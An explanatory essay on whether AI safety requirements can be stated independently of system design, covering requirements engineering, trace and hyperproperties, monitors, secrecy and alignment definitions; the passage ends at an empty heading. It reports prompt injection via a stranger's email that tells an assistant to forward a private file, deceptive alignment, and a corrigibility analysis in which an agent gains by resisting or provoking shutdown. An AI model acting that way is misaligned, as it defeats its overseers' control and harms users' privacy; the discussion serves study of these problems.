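# Can AI safety properties be specified independently of a system's architecture?

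## What it means to specify safety without naming a design

A safety requirement for an AI system states what must be true in the world once the system is in use. A requirement is *design-neutral* if its wording doesn't mention how the system is built. For example, "the assistant never passes a user's private file to a third party" makes sense for a language model, a hand-written program or a human clerk. A requirement is *architecture-relative* if it has a definite meaning only for certain kinds of design. For example, "the developer must monitor the model's written reasoning" doesn't apply to a model that reasons without writing.

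The difference matters most to people who write standards and laws, which usually have to cover models from many developers and stay in force while the technology changes. A design-neutral rule seems to suit those needs, but it may not be exact enough to bind anyone, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a developer has complied. Software engineers have disagreed since at least the early 1980s, before modern AI, about whether you can decide what a program must do before deciding how it will do it.

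### Requirements, specifications and designs

Michael Jackson, a London software consultant, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories worked out an influential way of drawing the lines. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, divide the world into a machine, meaning the computer and software that someone is going to build, and its environment, meaning the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects. They then keep three kinds of statement apart:

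- A *requirement*, $R$, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- *Environment assertions*, $E$, describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.
- A *specification*, $S$, describes how the machine must behave at its boundary, using only events that it can detect or cause.

The specification is good enough when

$$E, S \vdash R,$$

that is, when the requirement follows logically from the specification and the environment assertions, with no further knowledge of the world. The design does not appear in the formula. Any machine that behaves as $S$ demands will do, whatever is inside it. Zave, looking back on this work, wrote that when it comes to requirements the environment "is the only thing".

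Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so at every moment the number of entries must not exceed the number of coins. The computer cannot act on this directly, because the turnstile sends it no signal when a visitor enters. It does get a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier and when a coin drops, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The missing link comes from the mechanism. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so

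$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes},$$

and it is enough to keep pushes from exceeding coins. A visitor cannot push a locked barrier, and a hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. The specification follows: once pushes have caught up with coins, lock the barrier in under 760 milliseconds unless another coin arrives first, and keep it locked until one does.

A specification can be neutral about the software and still depend heavily on the equipment around it. The 760-millisecond figure comes from the damper, so if the zoo bought a different turnstile, the specification would have to change, but the requirement would not.

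Even in this small textbook case, one of the zoo's two requirements, that anyone who has paid can get in, was hard to specify without describing the mechanism. Jackson and Zave could at first state it only informally, as a promise that the machine "will not prevent another Enter event", and they made it precise only after adding the details of the turnstile.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, holds that people can state requirements without referring to the machine at all, but that some machine must be able to satisfy them. He imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state formally, but no controller could do it without changes to the lift, because ordinary buttons and sensors do not show which passenger asked for which floor.

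The scheme also shows how a system can meet its specification and still cause harm if one of the statements in $E$ is false. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine learning, attributes many failures to assumptions about the world that were incomplete or stopped being true. Aviation accidents have similar causes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify the system against its specification and safety requirements. They trace the failures to the safety requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

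This is also why safety and alignment are different targets. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, observe that much current research treats alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating that with safety, since a system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm. In Jackson and Zave's terms, such a system meets $S$, but $R$ does not hold.

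Engineers sum up much of this in the maxim that requirements describe what a system should do, not how it should do it. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat the maxim, as does NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for its engineers. The vocabulary is less settled. Bloomfield and Rushby use "specification" to mean a description of how the system should work, which is closer to what Jackson and Zave would call design. AI companies also publish "specifications" of their models' intended behaviour, some of which they call constitutions.

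### What "architecture" refers to

The boundary between the machine and its environment depends on who is building. In Jackson's example, the developers of an operating system's core must treat every other program on the same computer as part of the environment. Likewise, a company that trains a language model may treat an email program as part of the environment, while a company that sells an email assistant has to count that program as part of the machine. This difference in viewpoint also causes much of the confusion over the word "architecture".

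*Network architecture* is the layout of a model's computation: its layers, the connections between them, any recurrence, and the process that turns the result into output. *System architecture* is the way a developer combines the model with tools, permissions, filters and other software. The training recipe comes between the two. It consists of the data and procedures that set the model's weights, which are the numbers the network computes with. Two models with the same network architecture can behave quite differently if their developers trained them differently.

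Writers shift between these levels when they use the word "architecture". When Bloomfield and Rushby discuss architecture, they mean guards (simple external monitors that keep a system within safe limits) and layers of defence, and they say little about neural networks. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, use the word at both levels in one argument. They attribute a security problem to the way the network processes text and propose fixing it with software outside the network. A claim that safety "depends on architecture" can therefore be true of the system and false of the network, or the reverse.

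Most current language models use a network architecture called the transformer, which produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The program splits the text so far into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, which passes through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

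A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes while working towards an answer. It helps with hard problems because one pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, and written tokens can carry intermediate results into later passes. An overseer can also read it, though the model may leave out part of what determined its answer. How much the text reveals also depends on the architecture, since a network that repeated its layers many times before writing each token could do more of the work without writing it down.

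### Stating, meeting and checking

To call a safety property independent of architecture could mean any of three things, and they need separate answers:

1. Can anyone *state* the property without naming a design?
2. Can a system *meet* it whatever its design, or only with a design of a particular kind, or not at all?
3. Can an outsider *check* compliance without looking inside?

NASA's checklist includes a similar criterion for each. Under it, a requirement should be free of implementation, technically feasible, and verifiable by testing or other means. Jackson's example of the lift passenger shows that a requirement can be free of implementation without being feasible.

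A user of a plain chatbot uploads a file, asks questions and reads the answers on a screen. The private-file rule can be stated for this system without mentioning its design, but stating it requires deciding what "passes" covers, including whether a summary or a hint counts. If any influence of the file on what a stranger sees counts, the rule concerns what the system would have produced had the file been different. That makes it a hyperproperty, a property of the set of all the system's possible runs, so no single run can show whether it holds.

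The rule is fairly easy to meet here, and the network architecture hardly matters. If the service shows each answer only to the user who asked, and stores the file where nobody else can open it, the file stays private whatever text the model produces. This assumes the developer doesn't train later models on users' conversations. Otherwise, a passage from the file could resurface in a stranger's session. To check compliance, an inspector would want to see how the service routes answers, who can open stored files and what goes into the training data, but could ignore the weights. A black-box test, which covers only inputs and outputs, would be a poor substitute because a leak through training might appear months later and in a different model.

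Giving the assistant access to the user's email lets it act, which Bengio and colleagues single out as the important difference between such agents and earlier generative models. This ability exposes a fault in the rule's wording. A user who asks the assistant to send a contract to a lawyer wants exactly what the rule forbids, so somebody has to add "without the user's permission" and then define permission. The original rule was just as neutral about design as the amended one, but it was incomplete, and nobody working with the chatbot had a reason to notice.

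Meeting the rule is also much harder. The assistant reads messages from strangers, can open private files and can send mail. A stranger's message may contain an instruction to forward the file, and the transformer receives it in the same stream of tokens as the user's own instructions. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will keep the two apart. They sketch a proof that some hostile text will succeed with a probability above zero. Any such probability violates a rule containing the word "never", but the proof leaves open whether training could meet a rule that tolerated, say, one leak in a million messages.

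For a guarantee, Bhattarai and Vu turn to system architecture, using a conventional program outside the model that must approve each action. Such a program could enforce a specification in one of the forms Jackson prescribes, "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur". For example, once the assistant has opened a private file, the program would block messages to any address the user had not approved for that file. If information can leave only by email, enforcing this specification satisfies the amended requirement. The specification is stricter than the requirement because it also blocks harmless messages, much as the turnstile has to stop pushes to stop entries. Bhattarai and Vu claim the guarantee only for forbidden actions, so a permitted email can still do harm.

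How safety can be checked depends on the design. If the model alone protects the file, testers can send it hostile messages and count the leaks, but finding none is little evidence about an attack that no tester thought of. An inspector can get much better evidence if a separate program controls the outgoing mail, by looking inside the system to read that program's code and confirm that no message bypasses it.

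### The two positions

The case for design-neutral requirements starts with what people want from them. The zoo cares about unpaid entries and the user cares about the file, and neither cares how the system works. Rules limited to those concerns tend to last. The private-file rule needed one amendment when chatbots became agents, whereas a rule about monitoring written reasoning would no longer apply if models stopped reasoning in writing. Neutral rules also leave engineers free to find better solutions. Straub and Zelkowitz, in *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, use the term implementation bias for an arbitrary constraint on the range of possible solutions. When a requirement names a solution, NASA advises asking why anyone needs it, because the answer may be the real requirement. For the monitoring rule, the answer is presumably that overseers want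 to catch a dangerous plan before the system carries it out, and monitoring written reasoning is one way to do that.

Critics reply that a requirement with no design behind it tends to be vague, unachievable or uncheckable. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, doubts that engineers can separate "what" from "how" in practice, since what one person considers "how", another considers "what". He cites William Swartout and Robert Balzer, whose *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) calls the usual separation "overly naive". Jackson and Zave address this ambiguity by listing the events a requirement will refer to before they write it, which settles whether it concerns the turnstile, the admission of visitors or the zoo's profits. But somebody still has to choose which of these the requirement should cover, and knowledge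 of what is feasible will influence the choice. Siddiqi and Shekaran (1996), in *Requirements Engineering*, add that developers of mass-market software often work out requirements after they have outlined a basic solution.

General-purpose language models are an extreme case of this. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these models are components in a wide range of applications, so their developers do not know the environment in advance. Without $E$, nobody can derive $S$ from $R$. Checking that an implementation meets its specification is also hard, because it depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. NASA's checklist lists "safe" as an unverifiable term, alongside "robust" and "easy".

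Much of this is compatible, because the defenders of neutral requirements are mostly discussing how to state them, and the critics mostly how to meet and check them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept points from both sides. They want requirements free of "how", and a system architecture that includes a guard wherever engineers can give only weak assurance for a component. The positions conflict when a neutral requirement is clear but nobody knows how to show that any available design meets it. A defender of neutrality can keep the requirement and hold back deployment until a developer can show that a design meets it. A critic will expect regulators not to enforce such a rule and will prefer one that names a design they can inspect today, even if it is obsolete in a few years.

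## Formal theory: which properties can be stated as behaviour alone

In theoretical computer science, the standard way to keep design out of a requirement is to describe a system only by the runs it could produce. A neural network and a hand-written program with the same possible runs then count as the same system. Many ordinary requirements can be fully stated this way. Secrecy, which the private-file rule depends on, can also be stated this way, but engineers can break it when they fill in the details of a design or connect two parts.

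### Safety and liveness

A *trace* records one run as a sequence of states, $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces. A system with the set of traces $T$ has the property $P$ if all its traces are acceptable:

$$T \subseteq P.$$

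The definition leaves open what a state records. It could be every number in a computer's memory, but a design-neutral requirement can refer only to events in the outside world or at the system's boundary. For the zoo turnstile, those events are coins, pushes and entries. The rule against unpaid entry is the set of traces in which entries never exceed coins, and it applies whether a computer or a guard with a key controls entry.

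A *safety property* is a trace property under which some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, if a run breaks the rule, there is a moment by which it has broken it beyond repair. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for any continuation,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

The zoo's rule is one example, since no later coin can undo an unpaid entry. Another is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes to run certain stretches of code, called "critical sections", at the same time. "Safety" here refers to a rule's logical form and not to harm, so a ban on spelling mistakes is a safety property, but a rule that a fire alarm must eventually sound is not.

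The alarm rule is a *liveness property*, under which some "good thing" eventually happens. However a run has begun, some continuation would still satisfy the rule:

$$\forall \alpha \;\exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite beginning. Termination is a liveness property, and so is a promise that every request will eventually get an answer. Nobody can catch a violation by watching for a limited time, because the good thing might still be on its way.

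Engineers usually want both safety and liveness. Lamport points out in *Liveness* that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies mutual exclusion. Likewise, an email assistant that never sends anything satisfies the requirement that it never send a private file to a stranger.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains it. The difference $\bar{P} - P$ consists of the runs that violate $P$ even though every finite beginning of them can be continued to a run in $P$. Let $L$ be the set of all other runs. Then $\bar{P} \cap L = P$, and it remains to prove that $L$ is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning would have no continuation in $L$, so all its continuations would lie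 in $\bar{P} - P$. Removing them from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar{P}$.

For example, total correctness combines the safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer and the liveness property that it eventually stops.

The theorem holds for any requirement on single runs, however complicated, and does not refer to a machine. Such a requirement can be written without knowing a program's design, but a verifier needs to know the design to prove that the program meets it, because the proof works through the program's steps. To prove a safety property, the verifier typically finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, the verifier might find a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

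### What a monitor can enforce

Engineers can enforce a rule without proving anything about a program by watching the program run and stopping it when it is about to break the rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes one run, so its criterion must apply to runs one at a time. It has no access to future events, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later events would have made the run acceptable. It must also make any rejection after a finite time. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

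One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, starting in "no file read" and moving to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state it has no transition for a send, so it halts the program if the program attempts one. The conventional program that guards an email assistant's outgoing mail is a similar monitor, and it needs no information about the network that drafted the message.

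Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared resource, because time keeps passing after the program halts. It could enforce a limit of ten program steps, because halting the program prevents any further steps. Schneider's monitors can only halt the program. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, but they still observe only one run at a time.

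Schneider also warns that attaching a policy to a real system "can require a detailed understanding of the target". The ban on sending covers only the events listed as sending, and a large program may have obscure ways to get a message out that the list omits. The policy itself doesn't depend on the system's design, but the engineer who installs the monitor has to know the architecture well enough to find every way the program can send a message.

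### Why secrecy is not a property of single runs

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined secrecy exactly and independently of a system's design. They complained that the many "security models" in the literature blurred the difference between a policy and a system meant to satisfy it. They proposed stating the policy separately, as a set of claims about which users must not affect what other users see.

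Their definition of *noninterference* works by deletion. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let $\text{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after those commands. Let $\text{purge}_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ removed. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(\text{purge}_G(w))$$

for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$. If $G$ consists of the people who handle secrets, the other users' screens look just as they would have if those people had never touched the system. Goguen and Meseguer note that the approach applies even to entirely manual systems, such as an office of clerks with paper files.

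The definition covers only the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that $\text{out}$ captures everything the system gives its users, and they leave aside what people learn in other ways. A program that takes longer to answer when a secret is long can satisfy the definition and still leak the secret's length if the model doesn't include time. Stating the requirement therefore includes choosing what counts as visible, which is hard to do well without some idea of how real systems leak information.

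Noninterference is also a different kind of rule from the zoo's, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Three programs show why this matters. Each holds a secret bit $h$, either 0 or 1, and prints a single digit that the public can read.

| Program | Prints when $h = 0$ | Prints when $h = 1$ | Reveals $h$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always print 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
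| Print $h$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The third program has two possible runs. When the secret is 0, it prints 0, as the harmless first program also does. When the secret is 1, it prints 1, as the harmless second program does. Neither run reveals the leak on its own, so detecting it requires comparing the two.

Therefore, no trace property can express this kind of secrecy. Any set $P$ that accepts both harmless programs must contain all their runs. Together, those runs include every combination of secret and output, so $P$ also accepts the leaking program. If $P$ excluded any of these runs, it would reject a program that leaks nothing. Likewise, a monitor can detect a 1 on the screen, but not what the program would have printed with the other secret. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter safety property, such as the ban on sending after reading.

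### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, extended the theory by moving up one level. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, with each system represented by its full set of traces. The test for a trace property was $T \subseteq P$, which examines the runs one by one. The test for a hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is

$$T \in \mathbf{H},$$

which considers all the runs together. For the secret bit, $\mathbf{H}$ contains every system whose possible outputs are the same whether $h$ is 0 or 1. It includes the two constant programs and excludes the one that prints $h$.

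Many requirements outside security are also hyperproperties. "The average response time within each run is under one second" is a trace property, but "the average over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the others are. A limit of one leak per million messages, averaged over all of a system's possible runs, is a hyperproperty for the same reason. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also includes robustness, which typically requires that a small change to an input not produce a large change in the output, and so cannot be checked from one output alone. The paper surveys formal languages for stating such requirements and algorithms for checking and monitoring them.

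Every requirement that depends only on a system's set of runs is a hyperproperty by definition, so many requirements can be stated as behaviour alone. The main exceptions are requirements about a system's internal workings, which the theory can express only if the traces include internal states. Some definitions of alignment need this because they refer to what a model is trying to do.

Checking hyperproperties is harder. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who sees only the states a system produces and can restart it at will. After any finite time, the observer has a finite collection of unfinished runs. They use the term *hypersafety* for hyperproperties whose violation such a collection can prove. One example is *observational determinism*, which requires any two runs that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same. Two runs that start alike and then visibly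 differ refute it. A verifier can also run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one larger system. The rule that the copies never visibly diverge is then an ordinary safety property of the pair, so the older proof methods apply.

By contrast, no finite set of runs can strictly refute the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because however many times the observer has seen the program print $h$, the next run might print the other digit. A tester who saw the program print the secret a thousand times in a row would conclude that the output depends on it, but that would be a statistical judgement about likely behaviour, and the rule concerns only which outputs are possible.

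### The refinement paradox

Engineers usually turn a requirement into a program in several steps, starting with an abstract specification and adding detail until a computer can execute the result. A step is a *refinement* if the new version allows only behaviour that the old one allowed, which means that its set of traces is a subset of the old set.

Refinement preserves every trace property because it only removes runs, and if all the original runs were acceptable, so are those that remain. A customer can therefore check a neutral specification once and leave the design to someone else.

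The guarantee fails for some hyperproperties, including the secrecy rule for the bit $h$. Clarkson and Schneider give an example that takes five steps to follow:

1. A specification tells the system to print 0, print 1 or print $h$, and leaves the choice open.
2. If $h$ is 0, the system might print either digit, and the same is true if $h$ is 1. The possible outputs do not depend on the secret, so the specification satisfies the rule.
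3. As pairs of secret and output, the permitted runs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).
4. A programmer settles the open choice by always printing $h$. That leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1), which were both on the list, so the program is a valid refinement.
5. The only possible output is now 0 when $h$ is 0, and 1 when $h$ is 1. Anyone who reads the screen learns the secret.

The paradox comes from two readings of "or". The programmer reads it as letting the designer pick any of the options. The argument in step 2 holds only if the finished system can still produce all of them. If the system could print a 1 with only one of the two secrets, the public could infer the secret from seeing a 1 on the screen.

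McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, calls security properties of this kind "possibilistic", because they require that "the system could have done otherwise". In the paradox, the leak appears because the programmer removed some possible outputs, even though the observer has nothing new to look at. McLean distinguishes this from the more familiar problem in which low-level details such as timing give the observer new information.

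Goguen and Meseguer had recommended checking that the high-level design satisfies the security policy and that the code satisfies the design. Their own models were deterministic machines, in which each sequence of commands has a single result, so a programmer had no open choices to settle. When a design does leave choices open, code can satisfy the design in the ordinary sense of refinement and still break the policy. The policy still excludes the program that prints $h$, but proving that a program implements a secure design is not enough to prove that the program is secure.

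### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Composition causes similar trouble. Developers often build systems out of parts that others have already checked, and they want the whole to inherit the parts' security. McLean examined two systems running side by side, one feeding its output to the other (a cascade), and the other also sending output back (feedback). Generalized noninterference, the weakened form of noninterference that researchers use for systems with open choices, still holds in a cascade but can fail under feedback.

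McLean takes his example of failure from an earlier researcher, McCullough. A component receives secret requests and produces one secret reply to each. A public user can send it the command "cancel". If the component has no unanswered requests, it may announce "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. The user can't tell from either response whether there were any secret requests. The component might have answered them all before the announcement, and it might stay silent even if it had received none.

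If two such components are connected in a loop, so that each receives the other's replies as new requests, a single secret request will circulate forever. Assuming that messages pass between them instantly, one component is holding that request whenever the public user cancels, so they can't both output "nothing to cancel". They can both do so if there has been no secret request, so a user who sees both outputs knows that nobody has sent one.

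McLean put numbers on the leak. He supposed that an idle component makes the announcement half the time, and that each component on its own works fast enough to have cleared its requests before any "cancel" arrives. Under those assumptions neither component leaks anything by itself, even statistically. In the loop, the public user sees the following:

| Announcements seen | No secret request | A secret request in the loop |
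|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| First component only | 25% | 25% |
| Second component only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

McLean calculates that someone who controlled the secret requests could use the loop to send the public user about 0.17 bits per symbol, which is slow but enough to leak a password eventually.

Feedback can break possibilistic secrecy much as refinement does, by ruling out runs that the secrecy depends on. In a loop, each component's output has to be one the other can accept at every step, and this excludes many runs that the components could have produced separately. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and they gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is. An AI assistant that calls a tool and reads the result forms a loop with that tool, so a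 developer who has shown that each part is free of leaks cannot assume the same of the pair.

McLean also describes a stronger property, *separability*, that still holds under feedback. It requires anything that can happen on the secret side to be compatible with anything that can happen on the public side, so public events may not affect secret ones. A system could not, for instance, record public activity in an audit file and send the file out on a secret channel. An assistant that summarised strangers' emails in a private note to its user would also violate separability, even if it never revealed anything to the strangers.

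### Whether a specification can be finished first

Swartout and Balzer reached a related conclusion from the practice of writing software. They argued in 1982 that specification and implementation have to proceed together. A specification may require something that the available technology can't provide, such as a queue of unlimited length in a finite memory, and then the specification has to change. Building a system also shows people problems and opportunities that they didn't foresee when they wrote the specification.

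*Specification and Transformation* (Feather, 1984) reports similar experience from the same research group. The group had designed Gist, a language for describing desired behaviour without choosing an algorithm. Its designers made no allowance for how hard it would be to turn the descriptions into programs. Feather says the group did not expect to automate that work soon, partly because "discoveries made in the course of attempting implementation" may suggest changes to the specification.

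One of Feather's illustrations of Gist is the instruction "send this message by any route which will deliver it". It leaves the choice of route open, as a design-neutral specification should. But suppose the message is a secret yes or no, and the programmer sends every yes by one route and every no by another. Each message arrives by a permitted route, but anyone who can watch the routes can learn the answers. To prevent this, the specification needs a further clause requiring that the choice of route not depend on the message's content. Its author might well not think of this until someone proposed a routing scheme.

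This supports Swartout and Balzer's account of how people arrive at a good specification. It does not show that the finished specification must describe the implementation, because the missing clause about routes is as neutral about implementation as the original instruction.

Later design choices cannot undo a secrecy requirement that is *subset-closed*, meaning that if a system satisfies it, so does any system with only some of its runs. Clarkson and Schneider showed that these are exactly the hyperproperties that survive every refinement. All trace properties are subset-closed, and so are all hypersafety properties, including observational determinism. In the secret-bit example, the specification "print 0, print 1 or print $h$" violates observational determinism, because two runs that look the same to the public at the start can end with different digits on the screen. The requirement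 therefore rules out the specification before anyone can refine it into a program that prints the secret.

Observational determinism also rejects a program that tosses a coin and prints the result without ever reading $h$. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for allowing such visible variation. Real systems often do things in a varying order for reasons unrelated to any secret, and engineers leave choices open in a model to stand for probabilities they don't know. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so most chatbots would fail the test even with no secret in the system, unless the random seed counted as part of the public starting conditions.

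Neither version mentions an architecture, but anyone drafting a secrecy standard for many kinds of system would have to choose between them. The standard could require that the possible outputs not depend on the secret. Randomised systems can meet this requirement, but approval of an abstract design does not carry over to the products built from it, so an inspector has to check each one. The standard could instead require that the public see the same thing whenever the public starting conditions are the same. Every refinement of an approved design then inherits the property, but some systems that leak nothing will fail.

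## Theory applied to alignment: definitions that refer to internals and the limits of testing

It is possible to define alignment by behaviour alone. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, do so with a judge, a program $J$ that takes an input $i$ and an output $o$ and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model $M$ is aligned if

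$$J(i, M(i)) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

The condition applies to any system that turns inputs into outputs. The hard part is writing $J$, which means expressing what people want in a form a machine can use. This is the problem of *outer alignment*, and Melo and colleagues assume someone has already solved it. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, doubts that it has a single correct solution, because the word "aligned" encodes a moral judgement, and would have representatives of everyone affected debate its meaning. A judge that sees one output at a time also can't express secrecy or any other hyperproperty, although a judge that compared several runs could.

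Many alignment researchers want more than acceptable outputs, because a model could produce them throughout training for a reason that stops applying afterwards. Some definitions therefore refer to what happens inside the model.

### Inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a search. The training algorithm (the base optimizer) looks for weights that score well on a criterion (the base objective). The model it finds might also work by searching, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on a criterion of its own. Such a model is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is Greek for the opposite of "meta". *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to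 match the base objective.

Suppose a developer trains a route planner on maps where the shortest route always follows the main roads. The planner might learn to search for short routes or for main roads, and both would score equally well in training. They would differ only on a map where the shortest route uses a side street. In the extreme case, which the 2019 paper calls deceptive alignment, a model learns to behave as if it had the intended objective without being robustly aligned.

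The definition doesn't apply to a system that doesn't optimise. A lookup table that stores one answer for each question has no mesa-objective to compare with the objective used in training, yet its answers could be terrible. It may be unclear whether the definition applies to a large neural network. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood", and several alignment researchers have criticised the focus on models that search explicitly.

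Melo and colleagues use "inner alignment" differently, to mean that a model satisfies the judge, whether or not it optimises anything. A lookup table with terrible answers is misaligned under this definition. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective would count as aligned if its outputs satisfied the judge on every possible input, but nobody can test every input. The main practical reason to care about the mesa-objective is that it helps predict behaviour on untested inputs.

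### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They first describe this mostly as behaviour. A corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Most of these conditions could apply to any system that has an operator.

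The formal version assumes an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The programmers have a function $U_N$ for the agent's normal work, and the agent has a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues want a $U$ that meets five conditions:

1. It rewards shutting down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
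3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it leads the agent to maximise $U_N$.

The obvious approach is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and to give the agent a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves them alone. Interfering costs the agent 1 unit of work, and can either lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

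| Reward $c$ for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hinder a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by hindering a button press if the reward is too low, and by provoking one if it is too high. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results. In their simplest model, setting the reward $c$ to the most utility available without a press, here 10, removes any gain from interference. But the agent would then also gain nothing by repairing a broken button, which it should do under the informal description. They knew of no proposal that met all five conditions.

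*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post, stresses that these results are just consequences of maximising expected utility. They don't automatically carry over to a system that maximises nothing. A simple program that halts when someone presses a key has no $U$ for the five conditions to constrain, and Soares and colleagues agree that such programs are easy to write. The problem arises when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button. An assistant built on a language model may be that capable, but its developer never gave it a utility function over outcomes. Theorists can construct a utility function that describes any agent with sufficiently consistent choices, but that function needn't correspond to anything in the network. A model whose choices change with the wording of a question may not fit any utility function.

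The informal description still applies to such an assistant, and a tester can press the button and watch. But Soares and colleagues want more than good behaviour. They think it unwise "to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They also reject adding penalties for deception to the utility function, because the agent would still have an incentive to look for kinds of deception that the penalties don't cover. They consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if the search fails. A behavioural requirement can cover part of this by specifying how the system would behave if its restraints were removed. It can't rule out a search that would always fail, because that search never affects behaviour.

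### Demanding an architecture

Holtman suggests that people with a stake in AI should demand particular cognitive architectures from its designers. The term covers the connected parts with which any entity perceives the world, processes what it perceives and acts, so companies and governments have cognitive architectures too. In a law-abiding company, for instance, compliance officers block illegal proposals however profitable they are. Holtman describes an advertising system that copies this arrangement:

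1. One program lists the advertisements that the system could show.
2. An expert system, which applies rules that people have written by hand, removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements aimed at minors.
3. Another program estimates how much profit each remaining advertisement would bring.
4. The system shows the most profitable one.

Holtman argues for this on practical grounds. If stakeholders demand only that AI obey the law, machine learning researchers may propose a project to teach neural networks to read legislation, and stakeholders then have to wait for the results. But companies already deploy systems with a filter like the one in step 2, so stakeholders can demand one now.

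A system without these parts fails the demand even if it never breaks the law. Holtman also suggests that a regulator could manage some risks of advanced AI in markets by requiring the AI to plan with a deliberately incorrect model of the world. This is harder to apply to other designs because it requires a world model that somebody can find and edit. Holtman argues that every reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards how to act over time) builds some kind of predictive model, but notes that many popular designs merge the parts that the diagrams show separately.

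### Why no program can check every program

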